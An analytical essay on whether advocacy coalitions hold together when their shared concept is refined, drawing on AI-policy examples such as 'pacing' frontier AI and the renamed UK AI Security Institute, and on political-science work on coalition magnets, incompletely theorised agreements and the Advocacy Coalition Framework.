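# Whether coalitions hold together when their shared concept is refined

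## What refining a concept means, and what it means for a coalition to hold

A coalition is a group of actors who coordinate their work towards a common end while keeping their own aims and organisations. Its members often present their cause under one idea or phrase, such as sustainability, a nuclear freeze or AI safety. This shared concept tends to start out loose enough for people with different purposes to accept it. At some point somebody has to say what it means, perhaps because a legislator needs wording for a bill or a member suspects that the others mean something else. Scholars and campaigners disagree about what then happens to the coalition.

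Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, described a "fragile consensus" in Washington and San Francisco for "pacing" frontier AI, which means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable general-purpose models advance, but added that no one knew what this would involve. Everyone cited below could agree that "we should pace the frontier", but that sentence doesn't specify how much development should slow, who should order it or how long it should last. On the amount, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed a 15% cap on the computing power that companies put into making models more capable, and roughly estimated that it would delay runaway self-improvement by AI systems by a year. On who should order it, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort, while Lifland, Halstead and colleagues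 (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, thought it might be better to start with American rules alone. On duration, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wanted a pause as soon as possible and many years of slowdown, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had also called for pacing, thought a pause both infeasible and undesirable.

### Five kinds of refinement

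Refinement is any change that makes a shared concept more definite or alters what it covers. There are five kinds, which require different things of a coalition's members.

To define a concept is to state the conditions that something must meet to fall under it. The Open Source Initiative (2024), which maintains the definition of open-source software, did this for AI on 28 October 2024 after a year of drafting with outside groups. Under its definition, the developer of an open-source AI model must give enough information about the training data for a skilled person to recreate a substantially equivalent system, but does not have to release the full datasets. Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla defended that choice, arguing that a purer standard, which no model builder would meet, could backfire. Meta had called its own models open. It rejected the definition immediately, according to SiliconANGLE's *OSI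 clarifies what makes AI systems open-source* (2024), and its popular Llama models failed to qualify.

Operationalising goes a step further by turning a concept into something that officials can measure, enforce or carry out. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", but a company can learn very little from that phrase alone. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does once its developer has used more than 10^25 floating point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train it. This threshold does not define the risk, since the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Lawmakers could therefore agree on either the meaning of systemic risk or the threshold while disagreeing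 about the other.

Narrowing a concept removes some of what it covered. When Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up Britain's AI Safety Institute in 2023, he said it would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme (LBC, *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*). On 14 February 2025 his successors renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (UK government, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*).

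Widening a concept means including more in it. In 1994 the United Nations Development Programme complained, in a passage quoted in E-International Relations' *Human Security at Twenty*, that people had for too long understood security in terms of conflict between states. It proposed "human security" as an alternative that starts from people. Paris, in *Human Security*, objected that the new term was "so vague that it verges on meaninglessness" and gave little help to policymakers who have to choose between competing goals. His objection shows that refining a concept cannot simply mean making it clearer, because a coalition can change what its concept covers and make it vaguer.

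Replacing a concept means dropping the old term and using another. In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links government bodies that test AI systems, became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the network's "evolving priorities".

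Real events often involve more than one kind of refinement. The British institute, for example, lost a word and some subjects on the same day. Distinguishing the kinds is still useful because they give different people reasons to object. Narrowing upsets people who cared about the subject that was removed, whereas anyone can object to the number chosen as a threshold.

### Concepts and conceptions

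Philosophers distinguish between a concept and the different conceptions people have of it, a distinction that seems well suited to this problem. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) explains that if one person thinks the good is human flourishing and another thinks it is pleasure, they are contesting a single concept of which each has a different conception, rather than using one word for two unrelated things.

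The best-known use of the distinction is John Rawls's account of justice, which Brun (2022) sets out in detail in *Re-engineering contested concepts*. On Rawls's concept of justice, institutions are just when they draw no arbitrary distinctions between people in assigning basic rights and duties, and when their rules strike a proper balance between competing claims to the advantages of social life. The concept leaves open which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper, and a conception of justice answers those questions. Rawls and a utilitarian, who judges institutions by the total welfare they produce, hold different conceptions, but on this account they are still arguing about the same thing.

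AI safety is work to prevent harm from AI, though people often use the term only for work on catastrophic risk and loss of control. AI ethics is work on bias, lack of accountability and other harms of AI systems already in use.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) applies Rawls's distinction to the dispute between people in these two fields. Some critics reject AI safety because of the ideas they see behind it, such as transhumanism, effective altruism (a movement to do the most good possible) and longtermism (roughly, the view that people in the far future count as much as people now). Bristow and colleagues reply that the ideas these critics object to belong to one specific conception of AI safety, which takes a particular stance on the place of artificial general intelligence in human history. A critic can reject that conception, keep the concept and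 work on a better account of it. They think this also changes the tone of the argument, because a debate about which conception is better leaves more room for good faith than a debate about whether a whole field is morally impure.

If they are right, coalitions have a fairly good chance of holding together, because refining a concept would mostly mean choosing among conceptions of it. The members who lost the argument would still share the concept with those who won.

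Brun gives several reasons to doubt that rival conceptions share a fixed common core. People sometimes disagree about the core itself. Theorists of freedom, for example, disagree about whether "free" describes a person, a relation between a person and an obstacle, or a relation between a person, an obstacle and something the person wants to do. Working out a conception can also change the concept, for instance by exposing an unnoticed inconsistency in it. And a writer who claims to describe the common core is often proposing one, so the writer must show that rivals accept it. Some of Rawls's rivals did not accept his. The Lexicon reports that W. B. Gallie went further and held that people will never agree on the criteria for applying some concepts.

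Brun also warns that the parties may agree only on a broader category than the concept in dispute, and that agreeing on that category does not stop them from talking past each other. Bristow and colleagues introduce such a category when they write of "the concept of AI safety (or responsible AI more broadly)". Someone who worries about discriminatory police software and someone who worries about uncontrollable autonomous systems may well share a concept of responsible AI, but they may not share a concept of AI safety.

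The members of a coalition may not need to agree on a definition of their shared concept. Brun suggests that people can argue about democracy without talking past each other if they agree on clear cases, such as that Sweden is a democracy and North Korea is not. The members of many coalitions plausibly agree only on a few outcomes that they all want or dread. That can be enough for them to work together until someone has to rule on an unclear case, as anyone setting a definition or a threshold must.

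### Four measures of holding together

"Did the coalition survive?" sounds like one question, but a coalition can hold in one respect while it comes apart in another.

The most obvious measure is membership, which a researcher can track by counting the names on a list and noting who has withdrawn. But the count can stay high long after members have lost interest, because leaving publicly is harder than staying on the list, which takes almost no effort.

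Political scientists also treat coordination as part of what a coalition is. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) define coalitions by their patterns of coordination and their shared policy core beliefs, the basic positions that members take across a policy area. Paul Sabatier, whose definition appears in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Advocacy Coalitions*, likewise required "a nontrivial degree of coordinated activity" over time. The Public Welfare Foundation (2025) lists protests, lobbying and public messaging as forms of coordination. It also points out that rivals sometimes coordinate when both are committed to dealing with a problem. Joint activity is therefore weak evidence that the participants agree.

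Another test is whether members' tactics stay compatible, meaning that one member's actions help another or at least do not undo the other's work. Two groups that never speak can pass this test if one sues polluters while the other lobbies for tighter rules. They fail it if one wants a bill passed and the other is quietly trying to kill it, even if they meet every week. Defection can therefore mean leaving a coalition or working against it while nominally still a member, but a membership list shows only who has left.

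The last criterion is whether members still use the shared phrase to present their cause, in their own statements as well as in joint ones.

These measures can give opposite results. Suppose thirty organisations form an alliance for a clean river, including anglers, a farmers' union, a water company and some conservation groups. The conservation groups then propose a legal limit on nitrate in the water. A year later, all thirty members are still listed on the alliance's website and mention the clean river in their annual reports, but nobody has called a joint meeting for ten months. The farmers' union is lobbying against the limit, and the anglers are suing the water company. The alliance has held together if judged by membership and use of the concept, but not if judged by the other two measures.

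The network of AI institutes is the opposite case, because it kept its members after dropping "AI safety" from its name. Its founding statement in November 2024 committed bodies from nine countries and the European Commission to cooperate on AI safety (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The same ten members remained after the name change. They met in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first joint guidance on how to evaluate AI systems, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Singaporean and Canadian members also still called themselves AI safety institutes, so the phrase did not disappear entirely.

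### The problem of inference

If some members leave a coalition within a year of it refining its concept, the refinement may not have driven them out. Coalitions usually refine a concept after an accident, when a government has accepted their demand and wants exact wording, or when a large donor arrives with views of its own, and any of these events can split a coalition on its own. The cause is especially hard to identify after a victory, because the success that calls for exact wording also removes many members' reason to keep campaigning.

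The renaming of the British institute shows how much else can happen at such a moment. The same press release announced a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, and an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. An AI summit in Paris had ended days before, and the government had published a plan for AI and economic growth a few weeks earlier. If a group concerned with algorithmic bias had broken off contact with the institute that spring, it could have been reacting to the narrower remit, the criminal misuse team, the agreement with Anthropic or the government's general direction.

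Even the date of the refinement is uncertain. The minister told the UK Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities that the team had "always focussed on". If so, the narrowing had happened in practice well before the announcement, and a researcher who compared the months before and after February 2025 would miss it. But he had an interest in presenting the change as small, and his account fits poorly with Sunak's description of the remit in 2023.

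New money creates the same difficulty. Amodei published more detailed proposals for pacing on 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's stock market listing. The listing raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). An ally who became less supportive of him that December might have disliked the proposals or distrusted the head of a newly listed company.

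A split can also cause a refinement, as when a faction that wants to be rid of another proposes a definition because the other side cannot accept it. And coalitions whose members expect a definition to break them may avoid defining anything. The coalitions that do refine their concept would then be the more stable ones, and counting how many survive would make refinement look safer than it is.

The ideal comparison would be between a coalition that refined its concept and the same coalition, facing the same crisis or windfall, had it not done so. That comparison is impossible, and the nearest substitute is a similar coalition that went through the same events but kept its wording. Without one, the pattern of departures is some evidence of why members left, and probably better evidence than the reasons they give in public, which may be pretexts. If new wording drove members out, those it disadvantages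 should leave first and those it suits should stay, whereas if a grant ran out, the departures should be mostly among members who relied on it.

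## The view that vagueness holds coalitions together

People who hold the strongest form of this view think a coalition lasts only while its members can read the shared concept in different ways. In their account, each member joined because it saw its own aims in the concept, so settling what the concept means takes away some members' reason to belong. If new wording drives members out, the safest course may be to leave the wording alone.

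### Ideas that attract rival groups

In *Ideas as coalition magnets*, the political scientists Béland and Cox (2016) use the term "coalition magnet" for an ambiguous idea that draws together groups with different interests. To work as a magnet, the idea must be open enough to attract these groups, and a policy entrepreneur (someone who puts effort and influence into winning support for a policy) must use it to recruit them.

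Their examples are sustainability, social inclusion and solidarity. A timber company can take sustainability to mean replanting what it cuts, while a conservation group takes it to mean cutting much less. One party can support social inclusion because it wants unemployed people in work, and another because it wants higher benefits for them. In both cases the two sides could honestly sign the same declaration.

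Béland and Cox think vague ideas not only hide disagreements but also "awaken a policy preference in the minds of actors", as quoted in *Policy change and the persuasive potential of polysemic ideas* (Tubakovic and Cino Pagliarello, 2024). For instance, a trade union that had never thought about flood defences might start to want them once somebody presented them as a matter of solidarity with poorer districts. If they are right, a vague idea can attract groups that would otherwise have stayed out of the argument.

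Vagueness may also weaken a coalition's opponents. Skogstad and Wilder, cited by Tubakovic and Cino Pagliarello, argue that an idea with several dimensions keeps its opponents fragmented, presumably because they cannot agree on what they are opposing.

These ideas can also last. In *How framing strategies foster robust policy ideas*, Béland and Cox (2024) trace how solidarity and sustainability began as broad concepts for building coalitions around one large policy problem, then became robust as more people found them useful for justifying proposals. This is good evidence that a vague phrase can outlive the dispute it came from, but weaker evidence about coalitions, since a phrase can stay popular after the groups that first shared it have stopped working together.

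Eisenberg had made a similar case about organisations in *Communication Monographs* in 1984. Most teachers and researchers of organisational communication encouraged clarity, but he thought it a poor standard for judging whether an organisation works well. People in organisations have several, often conflicting goals and can pursue them effectively without being as clear as possible. He argued that strategic ambiguity makes organisational change easier and promotes "unified diversity", in which people support one statement while understanding it differently.

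He also thought that vagueness amplifies what people already believe about the speaker and preserves privileged positions. Someone who trusts the leaders will interpret a vague statement favorably, and the leaders can decide later what they meant. This gives the weaker members of a coalition reason to worry. They may be as free as anyone else to interpret the concept in their own way, but they will probably have less say when somebody has to choose one interpretation.

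### An example with nine organisations

An invented example shows how a coalition can lose members when its shared concept is narrowed, even if nobody changes their mind. Nine organisations want a measure to deal with the same problem but differ on how strict it should be. On a scale from 0 to 100, the most lenient prefers a strictness of 10, the next 20, and so on up to 90. Each will accept anything within 25 points of its preference. Each is also hopeful, meaning that it joins if at least one possible reading of the shared concept is acceptable to it.

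All nine organisations join while the concept could mean anything from 20 to 80. The one at 10 accepts anything up to 35, so it can hope for a measure at the lenient end, and the one at 90 can hope for something between 65 and 80. Narrowing the concept to between 40 and 60 leaves these two with no acceptable reading, so seven members remain. Fixing the strictness at exactly 50 also loses the organisations at 20 and 80, which leaves five. A strictness of 45 would keep six, and no single number would keep more.

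The example also shows a weakness in the case for vagueness. No measure could satisfy both the organisation at 10 and the one at 90, so at least one was bound to be disappointed, and keeping the concept vague only postponed their quarrel.

A defender of vagueness can reply that postponing a quarrel is very useful. A coalition of nine may win money, attention or a vote before anyone has to name a number, and its members may become more flexible as they work together. If each came to accept anything within 40 points of its preference instead of 25, the coalition could fix the measure at 50 and keep all nine members. I find this the most persuasive argument for starting out vague, but anyone who makes it gives up the claim that the concept must stay open for good.

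The numbers also depend on members being hopeful. Cautious members, who join only if they can accept every possible reading, would prefer a more precise concept.

### Agreeing on what to do without agreeing why

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described another way for people to work together despite deep disagreement, the incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on what to do but not on why. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) argued that participants in legal disputes try to agree on the result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, without settling any fundamental principle. For example, two judges might agree that a dismissed worker should win her case, although one cares about fairness and the other about keeping employers' promises reliable. Sunstein thought such agreements make a society more stable and let people who differ show each other respect.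 Writers on AI policy have since borrowed the idea.

Sunstein's argument supports the case for vagueness only in part, because his judges leave their reasons open but reach a definite verdict. He wrote that when people disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. A coalition that did this would stop arguing about what its concept means and look for a specific measure that everyone could accept. That is a kind of refinement, and in this case it would help hold the members together.

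Sunstein's later essay, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), added agreements on abstract formulations, such as "freedom of speech" and "equality under the law". He considered these crucial to making a constitution, because people who disagree about particular cases can still accept the same general words. This later version fits the case for vagueness better, because most shared concepts resemble these formulations.

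The two versions suggest that the effect of a refinement depends on what members must accept. In the river alliance described earlier, the anglers could back a limit on nitrate to protect fishing, and the conservation groups could back it to protect wildlife. A charter explaining why rivers matter might divide them. The farmers' union objects to the limit itself, so leaving the reasons open would not keep it in the alliance.

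### How voters read vague candidates

The example of the nine organisations assumes that people read vague positions hopefully. Tomz and Van Houweling (2009) tested this assumption with voters in *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*. Real elections are a poor guide because politicians tend to be vague in front of audiences that will not punish them for it, so Tomz and Van Houweling invented the candidates and assigned their positions at random.

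They surveyed 1,001 American adults in August 2007. Respondents first said how much the government should increase or decrease public services, on a seven-point scale from a large increase to a large decrease. They then chose between pairs of candidates. One candidate in each pair took an exact position, such as a medium increase. The other took a vague position, such as an increase of unspecified size, which covered three of the seven points. Half the respondents saw candidates labelled only with letters, and the other half saw a Democrat and a Republican.

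On average, vagueness did not hurt the candidates. Respondents chose the vague candidate half the time, with or without party labels. Tomz and Van Houweling also showed many respondents a matching pair in which a precise candidate stood at the midpoint of the vague candidate's range. The vague candidate did better than that precise candidate by 0.8 percentage points without party labels and by 2.1 points with them. The smaller gain could easily have been chance, and the larger one was borderline statistically significant.

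Most of the benefit came from members of the candidate's own party, among whom vagueness gained 5.3 points. It made no net difference among supporters of the other party. Respondents' guesses about where a vague candidate really stood help to explain this. They placed candidates from their own party 0.32 of a step closer to themselves than the midpoint of the range. They did not do this for candidates without a party label, nor did they place the other party's candidates significantly further away than the midpoint.

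Members of a coalition are probably more like voters judging their own party than voters judging a stranger, because they tend to trust whoever recruited them. Even so, these voters were much less hopeful than the nine organisations. A vague candidate's range covered only three positions, so a respondent could place the candidate at most one step from the midpoint, and the average shift was about a third of a step. Suppose each of the nine organisations likewise imagined a measure a third of the way from the middle of the range to the end it preferred. The concept that could mean anything from 20 to 80 would then attract seven organisations instead of nine. Narrowing it to between 40 and 60 would leave five, and all five would stay if it were fixed at 50. On these assumptions vagueness still helps, but by less, and a coalition that has already narrowed its concept somewhat can settle on an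 exact meaning without losing more members.

Some of the results suggest that organisations would be harder to attract than voters. Without party labels, respondents who disliked risk were about 9 points less likely to choose the vague candidate. So were those who were extremely sure of their own position, although the margin of error for that result just included zero. An organisation with policy staff and a published position presumably resembles this second group. When the precise candidate stood at the midpoint of the vague one's range, again without party labels, only 32% preferred the vague one. Tomz and Van Houweling suspected that these respondents took the description of the vague candidate as a criticism, since vagueness was the only difference between the candidates.

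Vagueness helped less in a test with a real politician. In *Medicare for All, Some, or None?*, Simas ran a survey experiment based on Kamala Harris's unclear position on healthcare before the 2020 presidential election. Ambiguity gave Harris little or no advantage over two leading rivals for the Democratic nomination. Among some respondents it hurt her against Elizabeth Warren, and it also made her less popular relative to Donald Trump.

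A voter in a survey gives up nothing by picking a candidate, whereas an organisation lends a coalition its name and often its staff, and can ask the coalition's leaders in private what they mean. Tomz and Van Houweling also presented the matching precise candidates as new people, so respondents never learned where a vague candidate they had already chosen really stood. Their experiment is therefore evidence that vagueness can attract people, but it did not test whether clearing it up drives them away.

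### Knowledge and solidarity in the European Union

Governments that negotiate over a shared policy are closer to members of a coalition. Tubakovic and Cino Pagliarello compared two ideas that the European Commission, the EU's executive body, used to win governments over. They call both ideas polysemic because each had several related meanings that different governments could connect to their own concerns. They distinguish polysemy from mere ambiguity, which can be unclear enough to cause misunderstandings and worsen conflicts.

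The "Europe of Knowledge" was the idea that succeeded. Governments had long resisted EU involvement in education, but in March 2000 they agreed to pursue common objectives and compare their progress. Germany and France linked the idea to youth unemployment and skills, Finland to jobs in information technology, and Greece to employability, social cohesion and citizenship. Germany and the Netherlands feared that benchmarks would let the EU interfere in their schools. Officials replied that they wanted "convergence and not harmonisation", and that the scheme would not impose a model on anyone.

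The later history of the Europe of Knowledge is a problem for the view that a concept has to stay open. In 2001 education ministers settled on three strategic objectives, and in 2002 governments adopted a work programme that ran to 2010. A common framework for comparing qualifications followed. The governments made the idea considerably more concrete and kept cooperating. They could do this partly because the arrangements were voluntary. A government could accept a benchmark without being obliged to meet it, and could still believe that the Europe of Knowledge was mainly about whatever it cared about most.

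Solidarity fared worse in asylum policy. EU rules usually make the country where an asylum seeker first arrives responsible for the claim, which puts a heavy load on states at the southern border. In 2011 the Commission proposed a "flexible toolbox" that let other governments choose how to help, with options including money, technical support and the relocation of refugees. In March 2012 ministers endorsed a framework for "genuine and practical solidarity" in much the same terms.

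More than a million people entered the EU in 2015, and governments had to say what solidarity required. The southern states took it to mean mandatory relocation. The eastern states took it to mean helping each other to keep out unwanted migrants and return them quickly. The northern states would consider relocation if the border states first applied EU law properly. By then the Commission had associated solidarity with mandatory relocation. It later dropped that demand and talked of flexibility, but some governments still suspected that it was bringing relocation in by stealth.

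This is probably the best support for the vagueness view among the studies discussed here, because the same idea kept the same governments together while it covered a range of measures and divided them once it stood for only one. It also suggests that a coalition cannot easily undo a refinement, since members remember the meaning that alarmed them. But the arrivals of 2015 would have strained any agreement on asylum. They made helping harder just as governments had to decide what help meant, so it is hard to know how much of the split the definition caused.

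Tubakovic and Cino Pagliarello do not attribute the different outcomes to vagueness, because both ideas could have several meanings. They argue that a successful idea leads governments to see a policy as in their own interests, and that this happened in education because governments trusted the Commission and one another and could cooperate voluntarily. In asylum policy, each government treated another's gain as its own loss. This explanation is plausible, but two cases cannot show whether trust, voluntary rules or lower stakes mattered most. The researchers relied on official documents and published research, offer the cases as illustrations and call their findings preliminary. Because governments cannot easily leave the EU over a single policy, the cases provide evidence about support for a measure but little evidence about membership.

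### Assent without action

Critics of vague concepts can accept that such concepts attract supporters but question whether those supporters will act. *The promises and pitfalls of polysemic ideas* (Hannah and Baekkeskov, 2020) examines this question in policy on antimicrobial resistance in Australia and the United Kingdom. It focuses on the role of "One Health", the idea that the health of people, animals and the environment is connected. Resistance develops when bacteria and other microbes evolve to survive the drugs used against them, and doctors and farmers both contribute by using those drugs heavily.

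One Health looks like a good coalition magnet. Doctors, vets, farmers and environmental agencies can all agree that health is connected, but a proposal to restrict antibiotics on farms would immediately set some of them against others. Tubakovic and Cino Pagliarello summarise the study as arguing that a broad idea of this kind can win support for policy instruments that would be divisive on their own. They also cite its conclusion that an idea with many meanings is not enough by itself to produce effective action. Farmers and hospitals can agree that health is connected and still not know which drugs to stop using or who should bear the cost.

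The same problem may arise among voters. In *Choice vs. Action*, Krupnikov and Ryan (2017) separated preferring a candidate from paying to vote, and reported on people who expressed a preference but did not pay. Tomz and Van Houweling's experiment may therefore have overstated how much real support a vague candidate can count on. A coalition that counts signatures could overestimate its support in the same way.

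Some of Eisenberg's followers instead see vagueness as a way to prompt action. *Strategic ambiguity in communicating public sector change* applies his theory to New Zealand's main science-funding agency and argues that vague messages can encourage the people an agency deals with to respond in varied and creative ways. That may suit an agency looking for new research ideas, but variety is less useful to a coalition trying to pass one bill, particularly if some members' responses undo the work of others.

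Where the vagueness lies may matter more than how much there is. *The Burden of Ambiguity* (2018) describes a cooperative that had both vague job descriptions and vague bylaws. The job descriptions made key positions dysfunctional and led to a crisis, but the bylaws let members reinterpret the organisation's goals and make the changes it needed to become solvent. If coalitions work the same way, they can leave their purpose fairly open so long as they say clearly who will do what. I would not put much weight on this case, because it is a single organisation whose members already shared a business to run. Still, it fits the education case, in which governments agreed on definite procedures while keeping different ideas of their purpose.

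If the critics are right, a vague coalition should have many members who often use the shared phrase but coordinate poorly. A campaigner who needs a long list of names for one week could reasonably accept poor coordination.

### Successes chosen after the fact

The case for vagueness also relies heavily on ideas that scholars already knew were successful. Sustainability, social inclusion and solidarity became famous partly because they attracted so many groups. Many other vague slogans must have attracted nobody, and few people study them. If vague ideas fail as often as precise ones, a collection of vague successes does not show which kind a coalition should prefer. Tubakovic and Cino Pagliarello themselves complain that researchers rarely compare successes with failures, and they included the asylum case for that reason.

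It is also hard to tell how vague an idea was to begin with. A researcher will find many meanings in a successful idea, but its supporters may have added those meanings after they joined, so an idea can seem vague because it is popular. Finland could connect the Europe of Knowledge to information technology because it was already taking part in the discussion. If only three governments had shown interest, the same phrase might now look rather narrow.

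The candidate experiment avoids both problems because Tomz and Van Houweling set each candidate's vagueness before voters chose, and recorded both the voters it put off and those it attracted. To study real coalitions this way, a researcher would have to list new campaigns at their launch, rate how vague each one's concept was then, and follow them all for several years. The list would need to include coalitions that kept their concept vague and broke up anyway.

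## The view that shared beliefs hold coalitions together

According to the Advocacy Coalition Framework, a theory of policymaking that the political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed in the 1980s, allies stay together for years because they agree on the basics of their policy area. The case for vagueness rests on nearly the opposite assumption, that members want different things and stay because nobody has made them choose. If the framework is right, a coalition could make its shared concept more precise without losing members, provided the new wording didn't change those basics.

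### Subsystems, beliefs and coordination

In a chapter of *Theories of the Policy Process* (Sabatier, 2007), Sabatier and Christopher Weible argued that policy has become so complicated that people must specialise to influence it. The specialists on one subject in one place, such as water policy in California, make up a policy subsystem. They include legislators, officials and lobbyists, and researchers, journalists and judges who regularly deal with the subject. A subsystem usually contains two to five coalitions.

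Sabatier sorts coalition members' beliefs into three tiers. Deep core beliefs are general convictions about matters such as human nature, liberty and equality, or the proper role of government. People mostly acquire them in childhood and rarely change them. Policy core beliefs apply those convictions to a whole policy subsystem. They cover how serious its problems are, what causes them, whose welfare counts and how much to leave to markets. Secondary beliefs are narrower, such as views on the detailed rules or budget of one programme, or on how bad a problem is in one district.

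Land use around Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada, shows how people can disagree at one tier of belief and agree at another. People there disagree about whether to develop land or preserve it, which is a policy core matter, but they might still agree to restrict building on steep slopes where erosion is severe, which is a secondary matter. Sabatier thought that preferences about the direction of a whole subsystem, such as development or preservation, might be "the stickiest glue" in a coalition. A demand like a nuclear freeze looks like a preference of this kind, so a coalition's shared concept may belong to the policy core.

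Sabatier requires the members of a coalition to coordinate, but the coordination can be close or loose. Some allies write a joint plan and carry it out. Others watch what their allies are doing and choose actions that complement it, which Sabatier counts as weak coordination.

Fear of opponents also pushes allies together. People remember defeats better than victories and interpret new information through what they already believe. As a result, they tend to see opponents as less trustworthy, more evil and more powerful than they probably are. Sabatier calls this the devil shift. Someone who thinks a ruthless and well-funded enemy is about to win has a good reason to put up with a clause they dislike in their own side's manifesto.

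### Which refinements should drive members out

Schlager (1995), in *Policy making and collective action*, lists twelve hypotheses that Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith drew from the framework. Three of them matter most for a coalition that is about to refine its concept:

- When a major controversy involves core beliefs, the line-up of allies and opponents tends to stay stable for "a decade or so".
- Members of a coalition largely agree on the policy core and agree less on secondary matters.
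- A person or coalition will give up secondary beliefs before admitting weaknesses in the policy core.

Together, these hypotheses imply a prediction about refinement, although none of them mentions it. Suppose the clean-river alliance has agreed that the law should limit pollution and now has to choose a figure for nitrate. The second hypothesis implies that members disagreed about such details all along and joined anyway. The third implies that members who lose the argument should give up their preferred figure before they give up the cause, so they should stay in the alliance, though they may complain.

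Suppose the alliance adopts a statement that farming is the main cause of the river's pollution. Beliefs about what causes a problem across the whole subsystem belong to the policy core, so a member who blames the sewage works cannot easily give way. This view predicts that the member will leave, or remain a member in name but work against the others. Under the first hypothesis, such splits should be rare in an established coalition, because allies who have worked together for a decade have probably already found out whether they agree on the core.

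This prediction conflicts with the example of the nine organisations, in which each member had a range of acceptable measures and left if the coalition chose one outside that range. On Sabatier's account, an organisation that shared the coalition's core beliefs would accept a figure outside its range, because it would give up a detail before it would leave the coalition.

### Early tests in the United States

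*Explaining Change in Policy Subsystems* (Jenkins-Smith, St. Clair and Woods, 1991) examined coalition stability and defection. Jenkins-Smith and St. Clair then published a study in 1993 of American offshore oil leasing from 1969 to 1986, which Schlager summarises. They compared the beliefs that organisations expressed about leasing, environmental regulation and the role of coastal states. Environmental groups formed one stable coalition and oil companies formed another, directly opposed to it. Federal agencies stood between the two, and shifts in their position coincided with the oil crises of 1973–74 and 1979–80 and with the election of President Carter.

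These results fit the hypothesis of stable line-ups, but they are not a hard test of it. An oil company has an obvious financial reason to favour drilling, so we can predict without a theory of belief that it won't join the environmentalists. Schlager also objected that Jenkins-Smith and St. Clair had identified coalitions by what their members said, without showing that the members acted together. She pointed out that stable beliefs might not produce stable coalitions.

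Zafonte and Sabatier's 2004 study of car pollution in the United States measured beliefs by coding public documents, according to Sabatier's chapter. They first had to decide whether car pollution was its own subsystem or part of a larger one for air pollution. They treated it as separate because it had its own title in the Clean Air Act, its own large units in the federal and Californian agencies, and a distinct community of researchers, and because different industry groups lobbied on it.

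Where researchers draw the boundary of a subsystem affects which beliefs count as core. A belief belongs to the policy core if it spans the subsystem. "Car makers should meet strict emission standards" therefore looks like a policy core belief if cars have their own subsystem, and like a secondary belief if the subsystem is air pollution and cars are one source among many. Two researchers who drew the boundary differently could make opposite predictions about the same refinement.

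Weible came closer to answering Schlager in his work on California's marine protected areas, where the law limits fishing. In 2005 he asked people in the debate over these areas which organisations they sought to coordinate with. Their answers clustered by shared policy core beliefs, which predicted coordination better than perceptions of power did.

The opponents of the protected areas provide better evidence about refinement. Recreational and commercial fishers both rejected the proposal and worked on the same side for a time, but they formed distinct groups within their coalition. They disagreed about what caused the problem, which is part of the policy core. They may have been able to work together because they only had to oppose the proposal. If officials had asked them for an alternative plan, they would have had to say what was wrong with the fishery, and their disagreement would have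 been harder to ignore.

Reviews of the wider research have not settled whether shared beliefs hold coalitions together. In *Evaluating the Advocacy Coalition Framework* (1994), Jenkins-Smith and Sabatier found that six case studies, ranging from Canadian education to American telecommunications, generally supported their own theory but showed that it needed revision. On its teaching page, the International Public Policy Association describes the later results as mixed. Researchers have found coalitions with shared beliefs, but it remains unclear whether members need to share core beliefs or whether secondary ones are enough. In *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems* (2025), Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues report that many studies found more agreement on the policy core than on secondary matters, as the theory predicts, while some found the reverse.

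Most of these studies examine who works with whom and what they believe. Even if their results were consistent, a researcher studying refinement would also need to know who left after the wording changed. Schmid, Sewerin and Schmidt note in *Explaining Advocacy Coalition Change* that the mechanisms by which outside events change coalitions are not well understood.

### Whether belief or coordination comes first

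If a survey finds that allies have similar beliefs, they may have chosen one another because they agreed, or they may have come to agree after years of meetings. Kammerer and Ingold (2025), in *The Hierarchy of Beliefs and Coordination*, tried to separate these explanations by following Swiss climate policy over almost two decades.

Kammerer and Ingold measured coordination using surveys from 2004–05, 2010–11 and 2021–22, in which organisations named their close collaborators. They measured beliefs using the statements that organisations sent to government consultations in 2004, 2009 and 2022. Seven policy core beliefs appeared in all three rounds, including beliefs about how serious the problem was and how far the state should intervene. The secondary beliefs changed with the proposals under discussion, such as a levy on motor fuel. Two organisations counted as sharing beliefs if their pair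 was in the most similar quarter of pairs in that round. Kammerer and Ingold then used a statistical model to estimate how agreement affected later coordination and how coordination affected later agreement.

Kammerer and Ingold conclude that belief and coordination reinforce each other. Organisations that shared beliefs were more likely to coordinate. Coordination, in turn, affected beliefs indirectly. It did not measurably bring an organisation's beliefs closer to its partner's, but the organisation tended to end up agreeing with others who already shared that partner's beliefs.

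Their comparison of the tiers counts more strongly against the theory. If the policy core holds coalitions together, agreement on it should predict coordination better than agreement on secondary matters, but it did not. On the model's scale, the effect was 1.18 for policy core beliefs and 1.38 for secondary ones, and both estimates were too uncertain for the difference to mean much. Agreement on a secondary matter such as a fuel levy seems to have predicted coordination about as well as agreement on a core one such as the role of the state.

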